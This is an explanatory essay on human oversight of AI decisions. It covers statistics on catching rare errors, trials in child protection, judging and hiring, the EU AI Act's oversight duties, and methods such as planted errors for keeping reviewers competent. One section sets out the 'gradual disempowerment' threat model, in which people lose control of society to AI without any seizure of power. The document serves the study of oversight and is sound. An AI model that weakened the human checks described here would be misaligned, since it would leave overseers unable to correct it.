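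Testing may miss very rare errors. If an AI makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 decisions, a test on 10,000 cases has a 90% chance of finding none. If the same system made ten million decisions a year, about 100 of them would be dangerous mistakes. High average accuracy is a good reason to trust a typical answer, but it doesn't justify removing the people who watch for rare errors.

Those people also need to know things that the AI gets wrong. Suppose two reviewers each independently catch 60% of errors, so together they catch 84%. If both learned the subject from the AI, and half of its errors come from misconceptions it also taught them, neither will notice that half. They will catch 84% of the other half, or 42% of all errors, and adding more reviewers with the same training could not raise the total above 50%. Models from different companies often share errors as well, so learning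 from a second chatbot may not help much.

### People whose job is to review

The best recent evidence for oversight comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which teams of social workers decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could consult an algorithm's score, from 1 to 20, of how likely a child was to be taken into foster care. They consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions and were free to ignore it.

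When teams could use the tool for a family, the children in that family later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. The teams' notes suggest that they paid more attention to things the score left out, such as family structure and recent changes at home. They did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. The benefits were greatest in complicated cases.

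The social workers had evidence the algorithm lacked, because they knew what the caller had alleged and it used only past records. They also had a specific decision to make and discussed it as a group. The trial shows that the algorithm improved people's decisions. It is less certain that people improved on what the algorithm would have decided alone, because legal and practical obstacles ruled out testing that, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate how it would have done.

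Judges have similar discretion when an algorithm estimates the risk of releasing a defendant. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, describes several studies reporting that judges often override algorithmic recommendations, and one that found some judges do better than the algorithm. Additional information about the cases helped predict the decisions of these judges, but not those of the less successful ones. The better judges seem to have used relevant evidence that the algorithm lacked.

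Oversight gave much weaker protection in an experiment that Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues published in 2024 (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some decided alone, some had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice from an AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, but the professionals were equally likely to follow either AI. A conference abstract by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues gives the rate as 55%.

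The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from this that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. But the professionals may have noticed the bias, since the researchers had pointed it out. They earned more if the applicants they chose performed well, and the discriminatory AI predicted more accurately (just over 91% compared with 85%). In interviews and workshops afterwards, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, a conflict that better training in spotting bias would not resolve. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

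Experts may also be unsure what overseeing an AI involves. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most participants who had to oversee an AI grading students' tests began by grading every test themselves, which produces an independent judgment but saves no work. Some proposed concentrating on tests with unusual answers, tests with zero or full marks, and tests that students had failed because the AI marked harshly.

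Reviewers can correct only the decisions that reach them, as *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out in a study of AI in public services. If they receive only the cases in which the AI reports low confidence, they never see its confident mistakes. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this problem for food benefits in the United States. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target for accurate payments by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 reached it when they also kept ordinary review of other cases. When the AI flagged every detectable error, 21 reached the target with flagged cases alone and 27 with both kinds of review.

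### When oversight gives false assurance

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that people must have discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people generally cannot do what these policies expect. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and do not reliably improve when given explanations or training.

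The policies can then do harm by making a poor algorithm seem safe to use. They can also shift blame from the leaders who adopt an algorithm to the staff who use it. Green's example is the arrest of an innocent man in Detroit after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective could have been more careful, but the department's leaders chose to use the system.

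Green also criticises guidance under which a decision counts as automated if the reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. Another problem with such guidance is that a low override rate can't distinguish an excellent reviewer from one who approves everything. A perfect reviewer of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time would disagree with it only once in 1,000 cases.

The child protection trial is a counterexample to the most pessimistic reading of Green's evidence, much of which concerns older risk scores in courts and policing. It also illustrates the kind of evidence Green would require agencies to publish, showing that people improve decisions when they work with a particular algorithm. A general rule that a human must make the final decision provides no such evidence. Green would also require agencies to get public approval before using the algorithm.

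### What European law requires

The best-known legal duty of this kind is in the EU's AI Act and applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

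The article also names automation bias. Providers must supply the system in a way that helps overseers stay aware that people may end up "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. This duty sets no limit on how often overseers may follow wrong advice and does not require anyone to measure how often they do.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Two people who rely on the same comparison software may share its mistakes, so the value of the second confirmation depends on whether the second person looks at other evidence.

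Organisations that use high-risk systems also have duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers much of what an overseer needs, but the article has no guidance on how to test competence or maintain it after years of working with AI.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the act in July and postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include those above, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. National Law Review gives medical devices and machinery as examples.

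The delay is partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and only one standard, on quality management, had appeared. The remaining standards could still specify how to test whether overseers catch errors.

### Could people lose influence gradually?

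Reviewing individual decisions is only one way people control what happens. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of society as a whole even if no AI tries to seize power.

They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests for two reasons. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems also need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and officials can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate influence, though it is harder to notice because it has always existed.

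If AI does most of the work, people lose this leverage. A government that gets its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to educate citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. Competition makes it hard to avoid handing control to AI, because a company or country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that does not. People might become richer for a long time while losing influence over what happens.

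Human skill can also decline before AI is good enough to replace it, because firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task have less reason to invest in learning it. The young mathematicians who are considering leaving their field may be an early example.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that collective efforts to stop the process could fail even if people noticed it, because the pressures reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people, for example, can use the money to influence politics and public opinion. Governments, markets and culture could fail to keep each other in check for similar reasons. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, those people become dependent on the state just as the state becomes less dependent on them. These arguments describe how resistance could fail but don't establish how likely that is.

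The comparison with oil states also has exceptions. Norway has earned large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, although it continues to tax its citizens heavily. Well-established institutions may protect people's influence for some time after the economic need for people has declined.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment on other grounds, and says they all assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people slowly lose influence. In several of the models of copying, the AI gets worse when too few people investigate the world, which gives people a reason to start investigating again. A decline in human knowledge could therefore slow the AI progress that drives disempowerment. This effect would be weaker in fields like mathematics, where AI systems can make and check discoveries themselves.

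Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to measure how far the process has gone, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but they report no measurements. They expect rules requiring human oversight to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value the rules sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to avoid them. The 83 hours of review per error caught is a small example of that pressure. A stopgap may still be useful if it preserves people's skills while they look for something better.

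### Ways to keep overseers competent

The simplest measure is to have people regularly do the work without AI. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, include such practice in a model of human ability, H, which changes over time at the rate

a(1 − u) − buH + r.

Ability settles at [a(1 − u) + r]/(bu), where u is the share of thinking that people leave to AI and r is what education and deliberate practice add. The number a sets how fast ability grows with use, and b sets how fast it fades with reliance on AI. If a and b are both 1 and people leave 80% of their thinking to AI, ability settles at 0.25 when r is 0 and at 0.5 when r is 0.2. If they leave all of it to AI, ability falls to 0 when r is 0 and to 0.2 when r is 0.2.

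Wu and colleagues present this as a conceptual framework, without supporting data. Polish doctors' detection of growths without AI dropped, which is a reason to try regular practice, but none of the studies of skill loss tested a schedule for preventing it. Practicing one day a month would take about 5% of an employee's working time. Practice on ordinary cases may also do little to prepare people for rare ones, and people need feedback from a source other than the AI they are supposed to check.

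Reviewers could also record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Green considers this promising and cites experiments in which it improved the use of algorithmic advice. But many students in Jones and colleagues' experiments still gave up correct first answers. Reviewers who decide first also save little work, so an organisation might require it only for a random 5% of cases. Out of 10,000 decisions, that sample would contain 500, with about five errors if the AI is wrong 1% of the time and probably one or none if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Such a sample can reveal a common problem but will miss most rare mistakes. A reviewer's first judgment is also not independent if they learned the subject from the same AI.

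An organisation can make errors less rare for its reviewers by planting some. Airports do something similar when software adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. If an AI makes ten errors in 10,000 decisions and the organisation adds 100 more, a reviewer with the rates in the earlier example would be right in 25% of overrides instead of 3%. Reviewers would also learn straight away whether they had caught a planted error, which is feedback they rarely get in everyday work. If a reviewer caught 60 of the 100, the organisation would learn that their true catch rate probably lies between 50% and 70%, which is far more informative than an override rate.

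Researchers have used planted errors to measure how doctors and others respond to wrong advice, so the method works as a test. Those experiments did not examine whether planting errors regularly keeps reviewers alert for years. The method also tests only for errors its designers think of, and reviewers who catch familiar mistakes may not notice a new kind. The organisation must remove every planted error before it affects anyone.

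Much of the problem disappears where a machine can check the output. Computer-checked proofs are the clearest case, but machines can also check parts of other decisions. For example, a program can recalculate a benefit payment from the applicant's income and the official rules. It can't check whether the income figure is true or whether the programmers understood the rules, so people still need enough knowledge to check both.

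AI can help people check everything else. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that helped reviewers check whether requests for default judgments met the legal requirements, and gave citations to support its answers. Courts can issue these judgments against people who do not respond to a lawsuit. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, or 6%, which implies an increase from about 88% to 94%. Reviewers also spent over 25% less time on each requirement, and made 62% fewer errors on one requirement concerning the balance of a debt.

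This is encouraging, but the reviewers were checking legal paperwork, not the decisions of another AI. An assistant that resembles the system under review may miss the same errors, and people may stop looking for anything it doesn't flag. The food-benefit simulation shows the value of continuing to examine cases that no AI has flagged. Reviewers who use such an assistant every day may also need to practice without it so that they can still judge its answers.

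All these measures need some people who know the subject well, but as AI improves, too few people may find it in their own interest to learn it. Governments, professional bodies or employers could pay specialists to keep investigating for themselves. In the economic models, even a small group that learns regardless of the reward prevents shared knowledge from disappearing. In the voting example, a minority of independent judges can identify the AI's mistakes if others know who they are and count their opinions separately. Since some judges outperform algorithms and others do not, it would make sense to choose the specialists by how many errors they catch instead of by seniority.

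There is no comparable evidence from real institutions that a small group of specialists can oversee AI for everyone else. Other people would depend on the specialists' honesty as well as their skill, since few outsiders could tell whether they were doing the job properly. New specialists would also have to replace them when they retire. If AI does all the routine work that beginners used to learn from, somebody will have to pay for beginners to do it too.
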